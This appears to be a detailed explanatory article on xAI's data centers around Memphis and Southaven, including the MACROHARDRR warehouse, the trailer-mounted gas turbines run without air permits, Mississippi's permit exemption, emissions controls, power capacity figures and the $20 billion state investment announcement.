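# xAI's $20 billion MACROHARDRR data center in Southaven, Mississippi

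## xAI's Memphis data centers and how they are powered and regulated

MACROHARDRR is a data center in Southaven, Mississippi, just south of Memphis, Tennessee, owned by xAI, the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023 and that makes the chatbot Grok. xAI bought the building, a former warehouse of about 810,000 square feet, in December 2025. In January 2026 Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, announced that xAI would spend $20 billion on the project, which he called the largest private investment in the state's history. Newsday reported that the state was waiving its sales, corporate income and franchise taxes for xAI, and that the county and city had agreed to much lower property taxes. It also reported that xAI's existing sites had brought complaints about air pollution near mostly Black neighborhoods. xAI was already running gas turbines without an air permit about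 0.8 miles from the building. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, filed a federal lawsuit over those turbines that April with its *Complaint* (2026).

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI in July and SpaceXSI in October. The company was still called xAI when it made the Southaven deal.

### Colossus 1 and its gas turbines

xAI's first Memphis data center set the pattern. On March 22, 2024 a subsidiary, CTC Property LLC, began leasing a former Electrolux appliance factory at 3231 Paul R. Lowry Road, beside the historically Black community of Boxtown in southwest Memphis. The 785,000-square-foot factory had sold for $35 million a few months earlier, according to CommercialSearch's *SpaceX Pays $185M for Memphis Data Center*, and SpaceX later paid $185 million for it. Musk posted on September 2, 2024 that the new computer, Colossus, was online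 with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips after 122 days of work, a post that Fortune (2024) reproduced. On its web page xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, the company adds that it had heard an estimate of 24 months, and that it doubled the machine to 200,000 chips in another 92 days. The 122 days start in May, when xAI broke ground. Counting from the lease gives a little over five months, which is still very fast.

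The building was ready before it had enough electricity, because the site's grid connection could carry only about 8 megawatts and 100,000 chips needed about 150. xAI made up the difference with gas turbines on trailers, which are similar to jet engines and burn natural gas to spin a generator. The first mobile generators arrived in June 2024, according to *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects. The NAACP counts sixteen turbines with about 105 megawatts of capacity by August 2024, and thirty-five with 421.4 megawatts by the end of March 2025.

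None of the turbines had an air permit. The Shelby County Health Department, which regulates air pollution in Memphis, held that temporary turbines did not need one, as reported in The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines*. It regulated such generators only if they stayed in one place for more than 364 days. Lawyers at the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a nonprofit that represents the NAACP, disagreed. Patrick Anderson, a senior attorney there, argued in Inside Climate News' *In South Memphis, Elon Musk’s Colossus Operated Gas Turbines Without Appropriate Permits* that nothing in the federal Clean Air Act lets a company install turbines of that size first and get the permit afterwards. He also said that a thermal camera had picked up heat from the turbines in June 2024, so even if a 364-day waiver existed, it would have run out by June 2025. This second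 argument is weaker because it applies only to turbines that had been there from the start, and by the NAACP's count more than half of the thirty-five came later.

People also disagreed about how many turbines were running. Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, and the Greater Memphis Chamber, the local business association, put the number at 15. In April 2025 the SELC released thermal images of more than 30 in operation, according to Floodlight's *A different set of rules*. The images are the better evidence for that date because a turbine that has been off for a while doesn't glow on a thermal camera.

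xAI applied for a permit in January 2025, about six months after it began running the machines. It applied as a "minor" source of pollution, which brings lighter requirements than a "major" one. Anderson called that the wrong kind of permit: by the SELC's estimate the turbines could emit over 2,000 tons a year of nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases from combustion that help form smog. Residents sent the health department more than 2,000 comments, most of them against the turbines. On July 2, 2025 the department approved 15 turbines anyway. Until that day, according to Wittenberg (2025), in *Musk’s xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*, none of the machines had either a permit or controls on smog-forming emissions.

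The permit required selective catalytic reduction on the 15 turbines, the Tri-State Defender reported. This system mixes ammonia into the exhaust and passes it over a catalyst, which turns most of the NOx into nitrogen and water. The NAACP gives the permit's NOx limit as 87 tons a year, a small fraction of the SELC's figure for the earlier fleet. The Greater Memphis Chamber welcomed the decision and described the turbines as "secondary emergency backup" for the site. On July 16 the SELC appealed the permit on behalf of the NAACP and the group Young, Gifted & Green. According to the NAACP (2025), the appeal also challenged the county's handling of the turbines that had run without a permit.

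At a public meeting during these months, according to the NAACP, xAI's vice president of operations, Brent Mayo, said the company would be "copying and pasting" what it had done at Colossus 1. The remark comes up again in the later lawsuit. The NAACP takes it to mean that xAI would again rely on unpermitted turbines. Mayo may have meant only the speed of the build, but xAI did go on to use unpermitted turbines.

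### Colossus 2, and which name means which building

By then xAI already had its second site, a warehouse of about a million square feet in Memphis that it acquired on March 7, 2025. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, dates the Colossus 2 project from that purchase. Lockwood's notes on the cluster quote a local report on the property records, which put the price of the land and buildings in the 5400 block of Tulane Road at almost $80 million. The trade publication Capacity reported the purchase within days in *Musk's xAI buys massive Memphis site to expand Colossus cluster* (2025).

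Tulane Road had the same power supply problem as Colossus 1, on a larger scale. In May 2025, the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), was studying options from 260 megawatts to 1.1 gigawatts for the site, but xAI had not made a final request. Cleanview also found that the building had only a small domestic gas line, which made a large turbine fleet next to it impractical. In July 2025, another xAI subsidiary, MZX Tech, bought a former Duke Energy power plant site about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi, and it had installed 27 gas turbines there by the end of the year. These turbines power the data center in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* suggests that xAI may have crossed the state line to get approval faster. That is a guess, and the old plant's high-voltage lines would also have been a reason to choose the site.

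The third building, MACROHARDRR, became publicly known on December 30, 2025. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Buys Building to Expand ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2025) placed it in Southaven, next to Colossus 2, and credited The Information with finding it in property records earlier that day. Baxtel's *xAI*, an industry directory page, lists a $659 million building permit from March 2026 for 312,000 square feet at 5414 Tulane Road. In September, Southaven's aldermen approved plans for a data center of roughly 660,000 square feet on a former police training ground, according to Strebig's *SpaceXAI and Southaven agree to $40M land swap* (2026). In November, Musk announced two Southaven additions called Gun Range and Spam, according to *Spam и Gun Range* (2026) from the Russian technology site ServerNews. Gun Range is probably the police site, judging by its name.

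| Building | State | First report | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, 3231 Paul R. Lowry Road, Memphis | Tennessee | June 2024, Greater Memphis Chamber announcement | Data center in a former appliance factory |
| Colossus 2, with MACROHARD on its roof, 5420 Tulane Road, Memphis | Tennessee | March 2025, Capacity | Data center in a former warehouse |
| Southaven power plant, 2875 Stanton Road South | Mississippi | July 2025, xAI's email to the state regulator | Gas turbines that supply Colossus 2 |
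| MACROHARDRR, 2400 Stateline Road West, Southaven | Mississippi | December 30, 2025, The Information and Bloomberg | Data center in a former warehouse |
| New building, 5414 Tulane Road, Memphis | Tennessee | March 2026, Baxtel | Data center |
| Gun Range, probably 8425 Tulane Road, Southaven | Mississippi | September 2026 for the site, Strebig; November 2026 for the name, ServerNews | Data center |
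| Spam, Southaven | Mississippi | November 2026, ServerNews | Data center |

A figure for "Colossus 2" can cover different buildings depending on the source. In the NAACP's complaint, "Colossus 2" is the single building at 5420 Tulane Road, MACROHARDRR is "Colossus 3", and the power plant is the "Colossus Gas Plant". Musk uses "Colossus 2" for the whole group on both sides of the state line. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the size of data centers from satellite images and permits, uses the name in roughly the same way. It counts nearby buildings with the same owner, usually those within 10 kilometers of each other, as one data center, and it lists all of Colossus 2 under Memphis. "Macrohard" is also the name of a Musk software project, chosen as a joke on Microsoft. Street addresses are the safest guide, but Tulane Road runs through both cities, so the number matters (5420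 is in Tennessee and 8425 is in Mississippi).

### Chips, watts and the wait for the grid

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that performs many simple calculations at the same time. AI companies use GPUs for training and inference. Training creates a model by processing huge amounts of text and other data and adjusting the model's internal numbers until its predictions improve. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a question typed into Grok. A large training run uses many thousands of chips with fast links between them, so a developer wants them in one building or in buildings close together. Inference is easier to spread over many places. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 on a 2024 iPad Pro would take several hundred thousand years.

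Newer GPUs do more work than older ones, so Epoch AI converts GPU counts to H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100. By that measure, the first 110,000 chips at Colossus 2, which are Nvidia's newer GB200s, equal about 278,000 H100s, the type of chip Musk switched on in 2024.

Data centers are also measured by the power they need. A megawatt is a million watts, and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. Colossus 1's first 100,000 chips and their supporting equipment needed about 150 megawatts, or 1,500 watts per chip, as much as a household space heater. Epoch AI compares 50 megawatts to the power used by a small city such as Albany, New York, and a gigawatt to that used by a city the size of San Diego. Electricity demand in all of Memphis peaks at around 3 gigawatts.

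Power figures for a data center can refer to IT power, which is the electricity the computers use, or to total site power, which also includes cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI puts total site power 20 to 50 percent higher than IT power. For the first cluster at Colossus 2, SpaceX's stock-market filing lists about 210 megawatts of "compute power". Epoch AI interprets that as the GPU servers alone and estimates 239 megawatts of IT power, which implies a site total of about 287 to 359 megawatts. Epoch AI ranks the largest data centers by IT power, but its study of construction speed uses total power to date a site's first gigawatt. In January 2026, xAI's finance chief spoke of 2 gigawatts of computing power across the Memphis sites. If that figure meant IT power, the sites would need a supply of 2.4 to 3 gigawatts. All of these figures are capacities. Average consumption is typically 60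 to 80 percent of capacity, because chips are idle at times and need maintenance.

Getting that much power from the public grid takes longer than fitting out a warehouse. In Memphis, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal utility, supplies the electricity and MLGW delivers it. Before connecting a customer this large, the utilities have to check that their plants and lines can carry the extra load on the hottest and coldest days of the year. Then someone has to build a substation to lower the voltage for the site, and often new lines or power plants as well. Each step requires separate approvals and has its own queue for equipment. At Colossus 1, the first 150 megawatts of grid power came in November 2024, after the computer was already running. Another 150 megawatts depended on a second substation, which MLGW expected in the fall of 2025. The Tulane Road building still had no utility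 power in May 2026, according to Cleanview. Cleanview also cites waits of more than five years in Virginia and in PJM, the grid region that covers much of the mid-Atlantic, but these are weak evidence about waits in Memphis, which is on a different grid.

Cleanview estimates that an AI data center can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt (Gaffney, 2026, *SpaceXAI’s Colossus data center is fueling a massive backlash*). At that rate, opening a 200-megawatt cluster one year earlier is worth $2 billion or more in revenue. This largely explains why some data center owners generate their own electricity on site, which the industry calls "behind the meter" generation. But anyone who runs a power plant must also follow the air pollution rules for power plants.

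### What an air permit requires

Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on certain common outdoor air pollutants, including ozone, fine particles and nitrogen dioxide. Each state then writes a plan for meeting the limits. Once the EPA approves the plan, the state's rules also count as federal law, and federal courts can enforce them. The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) administers Mississippi's plan, and a state Permit Board issues the permits. The NAACP's complaint is one side's pleading, but it is useful because it quotes the relevant rules at length.

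The owner of a stationary source generally needs a permit before building it. Mississippi's plan defines a stationary source as "any building, structure, facility, or installation" that emits a regulated pollutant. The plan exempts mobile sources, such as cars, trucks and trains, from construction permits, and the EPA controls them through separate standards. The federal emission standard for stationary turbines covers any turbine that does not propel itself while it works, even one "mounted on a vehicle for portability". But in July 2025, MDEQ told xAI that its trailer-mounted turbines were mobile and exempt for up to twelve months. The 2026 lawsuit contests that interpretation.

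A plant like the one in Southaven is a major source if it has the potential to emit 250 tons or more of any one regulated pollutant in a year. Regulators calculate that potential by assuming the equipment runs at full power all year, unless an enforceable limit holds it lower. A company can therefore stay below the threshold by accepting a limit in a permit, but not by merely promising to run its turbines less. At Colossus 1, the SELC's estimate of 2,000 tons was eight times the threshold, while the permit for 15 cleaner turbines capped NOx at about a third of the threshold. Minor sources in Mississippi also need a construction permit unless an exemption applies. Toxic pollutants such as formaldehyde have a separate and much lower threshold of 10 tons a year for any one of them.

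Under the Act, a new major source in an area that officially meets the air standards needs a Prevention of Significant Deterioration permit. The applicant must show with computer models that the plant won't push the air past the standards, and the public can comment. The plant must also meet an emission limit based on best available control technology. The regulator sets this limit case by case, at the largest reduction it judges achievable after weighing energy use, cost and other environmental effects, and the plant must keep to it for as long as it operates. The NAACP estimates that controls of this standard could cut NOx from turbines without selective catalytic reduction by about 90 percent or more.

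The EPA lists DeSoto County, where Southaven lies, as meeting federal air quality standards, but monitors there and in Memphis have recorded ozone above the federal limit for several years, according to the complaint. The EPA must act to change a listing, and Inside Climate News reported that the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an advocacy group, has criticized the agency for not doing so in the Memphis area. Listing the area as failing the standards would bring stricter rules for new plants. Under either listing, the law requires a permit before construction, and xAI's timetable depended on having power within months.

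## The Southaven power plant site and the first 27 turbines, July to December 2025

To get that power, xAI bought the former site of a gas power plant. In mid-July 2025, its subsidiary MZX Tech acquired the 114.49 acres at 2875 Stanton Road South from a local company, Stanton Road Peak Properties. *xAI buys Southaven property* (Bakken, 2025) cites public records of the sale and of an agreement dated July 16 that let MZX Tech build transmission lines.

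CoStar News' *Supercomputer project led by Musk expands Memphis property holdings* (2025) put the price of the site at $10 million. No public record can confirm that figure, but it is much more believable than the $10 reported by several outlets, including Bisnow in *Elon Musk's xAI Acquires Power Plant Site Near AI Data Centers For $10*. The $10 in the land records is only a placeholder. Mississippi doesn't make real sale prices public, as the news outlet SuperTalk explained when it corrected its own story.

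The power company Duke Energy developed the old plant in the early 2000s. In February 2002 the trade publication OGJ reported that Duke had hired contractors for four Southern plants of 640 megawatts each, with 32 turbines in total. If the turbines were divided equally, Southaven had eight of about 80 megawatts each. Duke agreed to sell the plant to KGen Partners in 2004. The $475 million that SuperTalk gives as the price covered eight plants, according to Electricity Forum's *Duke Energy Sells 8 Power Plants in $475 Million Deal*, and Duke had thought the group worth at least $1.4 billion more.

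By 2025 little of the plant was left, but the site was still connected to the regional transmission system. It presumably once had a gas supply large enough for 640 megawatts of turbines, which the data center on Tulane Road lacked.

Brent Mayo, xAI's vice president of operations, told a Memphis television station that month that "everything is still on the table" for the site, but the company's plans were more definite. According to the NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026), xAI met with MDEQ that summer to discuss a 1.2-gigawatt gas plant there, and MZX Tech's permit application for the plant is dated July 2025.

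### The exemption of July 29

A plant of that size needs an air permit before construction. On July 25, Mayo emailed MDEQ about "our plans to build energy resources at our property in DeSoto County" and accepted that the permanent turbines would need a permit. xAI also wanted to run temporary turbines at the site until the permit came, and Mayo wrote that this was allowed. He described them only as portable gas-fired combustion turbines, without giving their number, model, capacity or emissions.

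MDEQ agreed two working days later, in a letter from the chief of its air division, Jaricus Whitlock, *Determination on Portable Gas-Fired Combustion Turbines* (2025). Whitlock wrote that the turbines were exempt from permitting as long as two conditions held:

1. Each turbine is mobile, meaning that it stays attached to a portable unit (a flatbed trailer).
2. Each turbine is temporary, meaning that xAI intends to keep it on the site for less than twelve months.

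He based the exemption on Rule 2.13.D of the state's air regulations, which lists fifteen kinds of exempt equipment, including mobile sources and recreational heaters. The list does not include temporary equipment, and the NAACP made that one of its arguments when it sued over the exemption's legality.

The twelve months applied to each turbine separately, so one that arrived in December could stay until the following December. Whitlock set no limit on the number of turbines, their total capacity or their emissions. Because of DeSoto County's existing air quality, he "implore[d]" xAI to run the turbines in a way that limited NOx and fine particles. He also asked the company to tell MDEQ about any extra pollution controls, but didn't make the exemption depend on them.

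The arrangement soon became public. Southaven's mayor, Darren Musselwhite, wrote in a blog post on August 1 that the site would probably supply xAI's second Memphis data center, according to the Daily Memphian's *Southaven mayor on xAI, more MLGW customers eligible for cutoff* (2025). On August 4 the Daily Memphian (2025) also reported the permission to run turbines for up to twelve months without an air permit. The NAACP's charge that xAI kept nearby families "entirely in the dark" is therefore too strong. But neither xAI nor MDEQ publicly announced how many turbines were there or what they emitted. Much of that detail comes from emails between MDEQ and xAI's environmental consultant, Trinity Consultants, which the NAACP obtained through public records requests.

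### From three turbines to 27

The first three turbines arrived on August 1, three days after Whitlock's letter. Trinity confirmed to MDEQ on August 18 that they were on the site and described a plan for sixteen turbines. The plan had grown to seventeen by September 6, and Trinity reported on September 10 that xAI would bring in an eighteenth.

The turbines arrived faster than these emails suggest. The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), a later agreement between the state and MZX Tech, lists each turbine's arrival date. Fifteen turbines joined the first three between August 18 and August 29, so all eighteen were on the site twelve days before Trinity said the last one had yet to arrive. Trinity gave MDEQ matching dates in November.

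The eighteenth turbine is also listed differently in the emails and the inventory. Trinity called it an M35, but the inventory has no M35 and instead lists a TM2500 with the same 25-megawatt output. Both are trailer-mounted units built around the same General Electric engine, the LM2500+G4, so this is probably one machine under two names.

The number of turbines running on a given day is less certain. Aerial photographs from October 31 show all eighteen in place, and a thermal image from the same day shows at least nine running. On November 5, Trinity told MDEQ that all the turbines of the two main models were operating with pollution controls. The NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) concludes that all eighteen were powering the data center by that month. The thermal image does not contradict this, since an operator may keep some turbines in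 reserve or shut them down for maintenance.

On December 11, Trinity told MDEQ that nine more turbines would be on the site by December 18, for a total of 27. According to the inventory, six of the nine were already there, two more arrived on December 18, and the last arrived on January 6, 2026. However, the NAACP counts 27 turbines in an aerial image from January 3.

Trinity said that xAI would not run the nine new turbines until they had pollution controls. On January 8, the controls on the newest small turbines were still unfinished. If xAI did as Trinity said, the first eighteen turbines supplied most or all of the site's power in 2025. In late January, Floodlight's thermal images showed fifteen turbines running. xAI kept adding turbines and had 69 by July 2026.

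Some of the first turbines may have come from Memphis. An SELC attorney said in Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* that dozens of temporary turbines left Colossus 1 around the time similar ones appeared in Southaven. The sites are less than ten miles apart, and 14 of the 27 Southaven turbines are the same make and model as the permitted turbines at Colossus 1. A short move by road would help explain how xAI had three turbines at the Southaven site within three days of the letter.

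### How a gas turbine on a trailer works

A gas turbine has three main parts. A compressor with rows of spinning blades draws in air and squeezes it, to about 25 times its original pressure in a TM2500. The air then enters a combustor, where it mixes with natural gas and the mixture burns. The hot gas expands through the turbine, another set of blades, and makes them spin. The turbine drives the compressor and a generator, which produces electricity. The TM2500's engine is derived from an aircraft engine, which uses the same process to produce thrust.

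A TM2500 travels on two trailers. An M35 takes four, one each for the turbine, generator, air inlet and exhaust, and together they weigh 484,000 pounds. According to the manufacturer's specification sheet, which the NAACP attached to its notice, a crew can install an M35 within 24 hours of its arrival, and it starts in five minutes. Both models are mobile in that trucks can move them, but they stay in place while generating electricity.

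According to the same sheet, an M35 needs only compacted ground, not a concrete pad. xAI still installed concrete pads for all 27 turbines, according to the complaint, along with gas, water and electrical lines and at least ten transformers. The NAACP sees the pads as a sign that the installation was meant to last. The pads are weaker evidence that xAI planned to keep these particular turbines, because it was openly planning a permanent plant on the same land.

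All 27 turbines are simple-cycle machines, which release their exhaust without using its heat. A TM2500's exhaust is about 950 degrees Fahrenheit, and a combined-cycle plant uses that heat to boil water and drive a second turbine with the steam. General Electric's fact sheet lists the TM2500's efficiency as 36.4 percent alone and 50.9 percent in a combined-cycle plant, so the simple-cycle version burns about 40 percent more gas for the same electricity. For this reason, Daniel Cohan, an engineering professor at Rice University, called xAI's choice "quick and dirty" in Scientific American.

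Combined-cycle plants also take longer to build and to start. The Tennessee Valley Authority runs one in Southaven that needs about an hour to reach full power, according to the agency's *Southaven Combined Cycle Plant*.

### Water injection and selective catalytic reduction

NOx forms in a turbine because the flame is hot enough to make nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine. To reduce NOx emissions, xAI cooled the flame in its larger turbines and removed NOx from the exhaust of its smaller ones.

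In water injection, pumps spray water into the combustor, where it absorbs heat as it turns to steam and lowers the flame's peak temperature. Operators first remove minerals from the water that would otherwise build up on the blades. Trinity calls this "demin" water in its emails. The M35's specification sheet lists NOx emissions of 3.72 grams per kilowatt-hour without water and 0.40 grams with it, a cut of 89 percent. At 25 megawatts, the turbine would use about 1,300 gallons of water an hour.

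The cooler flame also burns the gas less completely. According to the same sheet, water injection raises carbon monoxide emissions from 0.04 to 0.77 grams per kilowatt-hour, and the turbine needs almost 3 percent more fuel.

Selective catalytic reduction, which the Colossus 1 permit also requires, leaves the flame alone and treats the exhaust with ammonia. The catalyst speeds up the reaction without being consumed. For nitric oxide, the main part of NOx in turbine exhaust, the reaction is:

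4 NO + 4 NH₃ + O₂ → 4 N₂ + 6 H₂O

The equipment is bulky, and on xAI's smaller turbines it includes a large exhaust duct and a stack as tall as a three-story building. These turbines also have an oxidation catalyst, which turns carbon monoxide and unburned organic compounds mostly into carbon dioxide and water.

The fourteen smaller turbines are SMT-130s, short for Solar Mobile Turbomachinery Titan 130. They burn gas; "Solar" is a brand name. Trinity told MDEQ that the TM2500s emitted NOx at 25 parts per million of exhaust and that the SMT-130s matched the rate of 2 parts per million in MZX Tech's permit application. The public could not check these numbers in 2025 because the turbines had no permit and none of the monitoring that comes with one.

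The TM2500 can also work with selective catalytic reduction. The NAACP notes that the TVA proposed using it on six new TM2500s at its Allen plant in Memphis. But the TVA was planning a permanent installation and had time to design it.

### Where the 495 megawatts come from

The NAACP lists the 27 turbines by model in its complaint and bases its capacity figures on Trinity's emails:

| Model | Turbines | Megawatts each | Total megawatts | NOx control |
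|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT-130 | 14 | 13 | 182 | Selective catalytic reduction |
| TM2500, generation 6 | 4 | 22 | 88 | Water injection |
| TM2500, generation 7 | 5 | 25 | 125 | Water injection |
| TM2500, generation 8 | 3 | 25 | 75 | Water injection |
| M35 | 1 | 25 | 25 | Water injection |
| All | 27 | | 495 | |

The fourteen SMT-130s of 13 megawatts each, four turbines of 22 megawatts and nine of 25 megawatts had a total capacity of 495 megawatts. The SMT-130s made up just over half of the turbines but only 37 percent of the capacity. The other 63 percent came from turbines without selective catalytic reduction.

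Totals for the same turbines vary with how they are rated. In September Trinity put the first eighteen at 400.5 megawatts, using 16.5 megawatts for each SMT-130, 25 for each TM2500 and 35 for the M35. Its later, lower ratings bring the same eighteen to 354 megawatts. The inventory in the state's agreement lists both nameplate capacity, which is the manufacturer's rating, and the output expected at the site. By my addition, the first 27 turbines come to about 576 megawatts by nameplate and 505 by expected output, so the 495-megawatt figure is conservative. The expected outputs are for air at 59 degrees Fahrenheit, and a turbine produces less on a hot day because warm air is thinner.

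The first cluster at Colossus 2 needs an estimated 287 to 359 megawatts, including cooling. The first eighteen turbines could supply 354 megawatts, which was about enough but left almost no spare capacity if the cluster ran at full load. The next nine added 141 megawatts, enough to cover several breakdowns or power the next batch of chips.

### Sending the power to Tennessee

The computers were about a mile north of the turbines, across the state line. xAI built its own medium-voltage power lines between the two sites, which SemiAnalysis identified along with a first group of Tesla Megapacks near the data center. (SemiAnalysis also counted seven 35-megawatt turbines at the plant. That doesn't match the state's inventory, in which the seven SMT-130s of the first group are rated at about 16.5 megawatts each.)

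An M35's generator produces electricity at 13,800 volts. Transformers can raise the voltage to send the power to the data center and lower it again there. A higher voltage carries the same power with less current, and halving the current cuts the energy lost as heat in the wires to a quarter. Over a mile, medium voltage is high enough to keep these losses small. A training run can make thousands of chips start or pause at the same moment, and Megapacks, which are container-sized batteries, can respond to these changes in demand faster than a gas turbine can.

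With its own lines, xAI didn't need the public grid to deliver the power. The location also put the turbines' emissions under MDEQ instead of the Shelby County Health Department. The technology news site The Decoder reported that xAI moved its power generation across the state line to avoid local resistance to turbines in Memphis. Musselwhite's explanation was that once xAI owned the Tulane Road building, the industrial land just south of it was a convenient place to expand.

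### Why xAI didn't wait for the grid

The main argument for on-site generation is speed. General Electric estimates in a brochure that a trailer-mounted TM2500 can earn its first electricity revenue about one month after it is ordered, compared with six months for other gas turbines and sixteen months for a combined-cycle plant. It gives the example of a deal to supply Egypt with twenty TM2500s, totaling 500 megawatts, within six months. xAI assembled almost as much capacity in a little over five months, although the last nine turbines were not yet ready to run.

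The alternatives, utility power and a permanent plant, were slower. The data center still had no utility power half a year after the first eighteen turbines began supplying it. xAI could not have had its permanent plant by then either. MZX Tech applied for that plant's permit on August 22, 2025, received it on March 11, 2026, and still had to build the plant.

By Cleanview's revenue estimate, half a year of the first Colossus 2 cluster is worth a little over $1 billion. That is only a rough guide to xAI's gain, because xAI used the cluster to train Grok, and training does not itself earn revenue. Instead, xAI got a newer model sooner, while its competitors were also adding chips as fast as they could.

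But the need for speed doesn't by itself explain why most of the capacity lacked selective catalytic reduction, the stronger pollution control. On September 6, five weeks after the first delivery, Trinity reported that it had been installed on six of the seven SMT-130s then on the site. Work on the second group took longer and was still unfinished on January 8, almost six weeks after the group's first machines arrived. So the delay for the small turbines was a matter of weeks. Fitting the larger TM2500s might have taken longer, and xAI ran them with water injection instead.

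## The MACROHARDRR purchase and the $20 billion announcement, December 2025 to January 2026

xAI bought a third building for its computers while the last of those turbines were arriving. The building was a warehouse at 2400 Stateline Road, a short drive from the turbines, and the buyer was MZX Tech, the subsidiary that also owns the power plant site. Our Tupelo's *Is Elon Musk's xAI adding another data center in DeSoto County* cites property records that date the sale to December 23, 2025.

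Musk announced the purchase on X a week later, on December 30. He wrote that the building was called MACROHARDRR and would take xAI's "training compute to almost 2GW", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Musk purchases third building at Memphis site to expand xAI's training capacity*. He didn't give its location, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI buys third building to expand AI compute power* (2025) noted.

The name builds on Macrohard, a play on "Microsoft" and the name of Musk's project to have AI agents write software from scratch. In early December, Musk replied to a satellite image of "Macrohard" on the roof of Colossus 2 with "MACROHARDER coming soon", according to The Decoder's *xAI snaps up Mississippi warehouse for third massive data center*. MACROHARDRR replaces the E in MACROHARDER with an R.

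### The warehouse

The building dates from June 2021 and stands in the Stateline Road Industrial Park. EQT Exeter's leasing brochure, *2400 Stateline Road*, lists 810,258 square feet on 48.6 acres, with concrete walls, 36 feet of clear height and 88 loading docks. The building is more than a quarter of a mile long. LoopNet's *2400 Stateline Rd W, Southaven, MS 38671*, a property listing that draws on county tax records, gives 811,203 square feet. News reports often round the figure to 800,000.

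The developer designed the building as a distribution center, with truck docks on opposite sides so that goods could enter on one side and leave on the other. It is unclear how much anyone used it that way, and it may have stood empty for much of the time before xAI bought it. It was for lease in January 2022, according to LoopNet, and an undated brochure from EQT Exeter offers the whole building, with only 1,000 square feet of office space.

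EQT Exeter, a real estate investment company, is the most likely seller because a brochure for tenants shows that it handled the leasing itself, but that doesn't prove it owned the warehouse. The price isn't public, and neither is the price of the power plant site. At the roughly $80 a square foot that xAI paid on Tulane Road earlier that year, the warehouse would have cost around $65 million. Even twice that would be less than 1 percent of the $20 billion.

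### What xAI and the governor promised

Governor Reeves announced the project in Southaven on January 8, 2026. Hardiman (2026), in *Leaders tout xAI's investment in Southaven data center*, identifies two xAI executives at the event: the chief financial officer, Anthony Armstrong, and the general counsel, James Burnham. Musk wasn't there, but he supplied a statement for the press release, the Office of Governor Tate Reeves' *Tech leader xAI investing more than $20 billion in Southaven* (2026). The release contains four promises that someone could later check:

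1. The project will represent an investment of more than $20 billion.
2. It will create "hundreds of permanent jobs throughout DeSoto County".
3. On completion, the data center will bring xAI's computing power to nearly 2 gigawatts.
4. xAI expects to begin data center operations in Southaven in February 2026.

At the event, Reeves also predicted "thousands of indirect, subcontracting jobs", SuperTalk reported. That prediction is much harder to check because the count depends on which jobs are considered indirect and how long they have to last. The governor's office also released a fact sheet that described environmental responsibility as a "core commitment" for xAI, according to Newsday. Without an emissions limit or some other measure, no one can tell whether xAI has kept that commitment.

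It is unclear how much of xAI's activity in Southaven the $20 billion includes. The governor's office linked the sum to the data center, while SuperTalk described it as covering a data center "and additional computing infrastructure". The press release has no breakdown or deadline and doesn't specify whether the power plant counts. xAI could therefore reach the total with chips it buys years later, or with other buildings in the city, such as the two that Musk announced in November 2026.

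The jobs promise is also vague. "Hundreds" could mean 200 or 900, and the jobs can be anywhere in the county. DeSoto County News reported that Mayor Musselwhite had used the same word earlier, when he expected xAI's investment in Southaven to be similar to the several billion dollars it had spent in Memphis. He was referring only to the initial phase, so the two statements don't necessarily conflict. But the expected investment had since grown several times over, and officials still weren't promising thousands of permanent jobs.

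The 2 gigawatts are the combined total for all of xAI's data centers in the Memphis area. Musk said in the press release that MACROHARDRR "pushes our Colossus training compute to ~2GW". Armstrong likewise spoke of "about two gigawatts of coherent compute in this area" once everything was online. By "coherent" he presumably meant that the chips could work together on one training run. Some of the coverage attributed the total to the Southaven site alone. DeSoto County News' *xAI announces record-breaking $20 billion supercomputer investment in Southaven*, for example, reported that "the site" would eventually support about two gigawatts.

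Two gigawatts would be a lot for one converted warehouse. Colossus 1 is almost the same size, and at 1,500 watts per chip its first 200,000 chips need about 300 megawatts. Newer equipment uses more power in the same floor space, but 2 gigawatts is almost seven times as much. Neither Musk's post nor the press release has a figure for MACROHARDRR alone, so the building's share of the promised total can't be checked.

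Only one of the four promises has a date, February 2026, and it applies to MACROHARDRR itself. The schedule was very short, since even the last day of February was 67 days after the purchase, a little over half of the 122 days xAI took to build the first stage of Colossus 1. But "operations" could mean a few rows of computers in one corner of the building, and the press release says only that xAI "expects" operations in February.

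### Mississippi's earlier record projects

Reeves called the project the largest in Mississippi's history, and by announced investment he was right. The previous record was Amazon's $10 billion plan for data centers in Madison County, according to *Amazon Web Services Breaks Ground on Largest Economic Development Project* (Office of Governor Tate Reeves, 2024). Amazon's project was four times the size of the one before it, according to the Mississippi Economic Council's website, MSMEC. The record therefore rose from about $2.5 billion to more than $20 billion in around two years.

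Two other data center projects ranked near Amazon's and xAI's among the state's largest. Compass Datacenters planned a $10 billion campus in Meridian, and AVAIO Digital planned a $6 billion campus in Brandon. The Office of Governor Tate Reeves' *AVAIO Digital to locate $6 billion data center campus in Rankin County* (2025) announced the Brandon campus in August 2025, when it was the third-largest project in the state's history. The four projects total $46 billion. SuperTalk put private investment in Mississippi since Reeves took office in 2020 at $69 billion, so the four account for about two-thirds of that total if it includes xAI's project.

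The ranking looks different by jobs. This table uses the investment and permanent jobs that each project's backers announced, along with a battery plant that three truck and engine makers planned in Marshall County:

| Project | Planned investment | Permanent jobs | Investment per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery plant, Marshall County | $1.9 billion | 2,000 | About $1 million |
| Amazon, Madison County | $10 billion | At least 1,000 | Up to $10 million |
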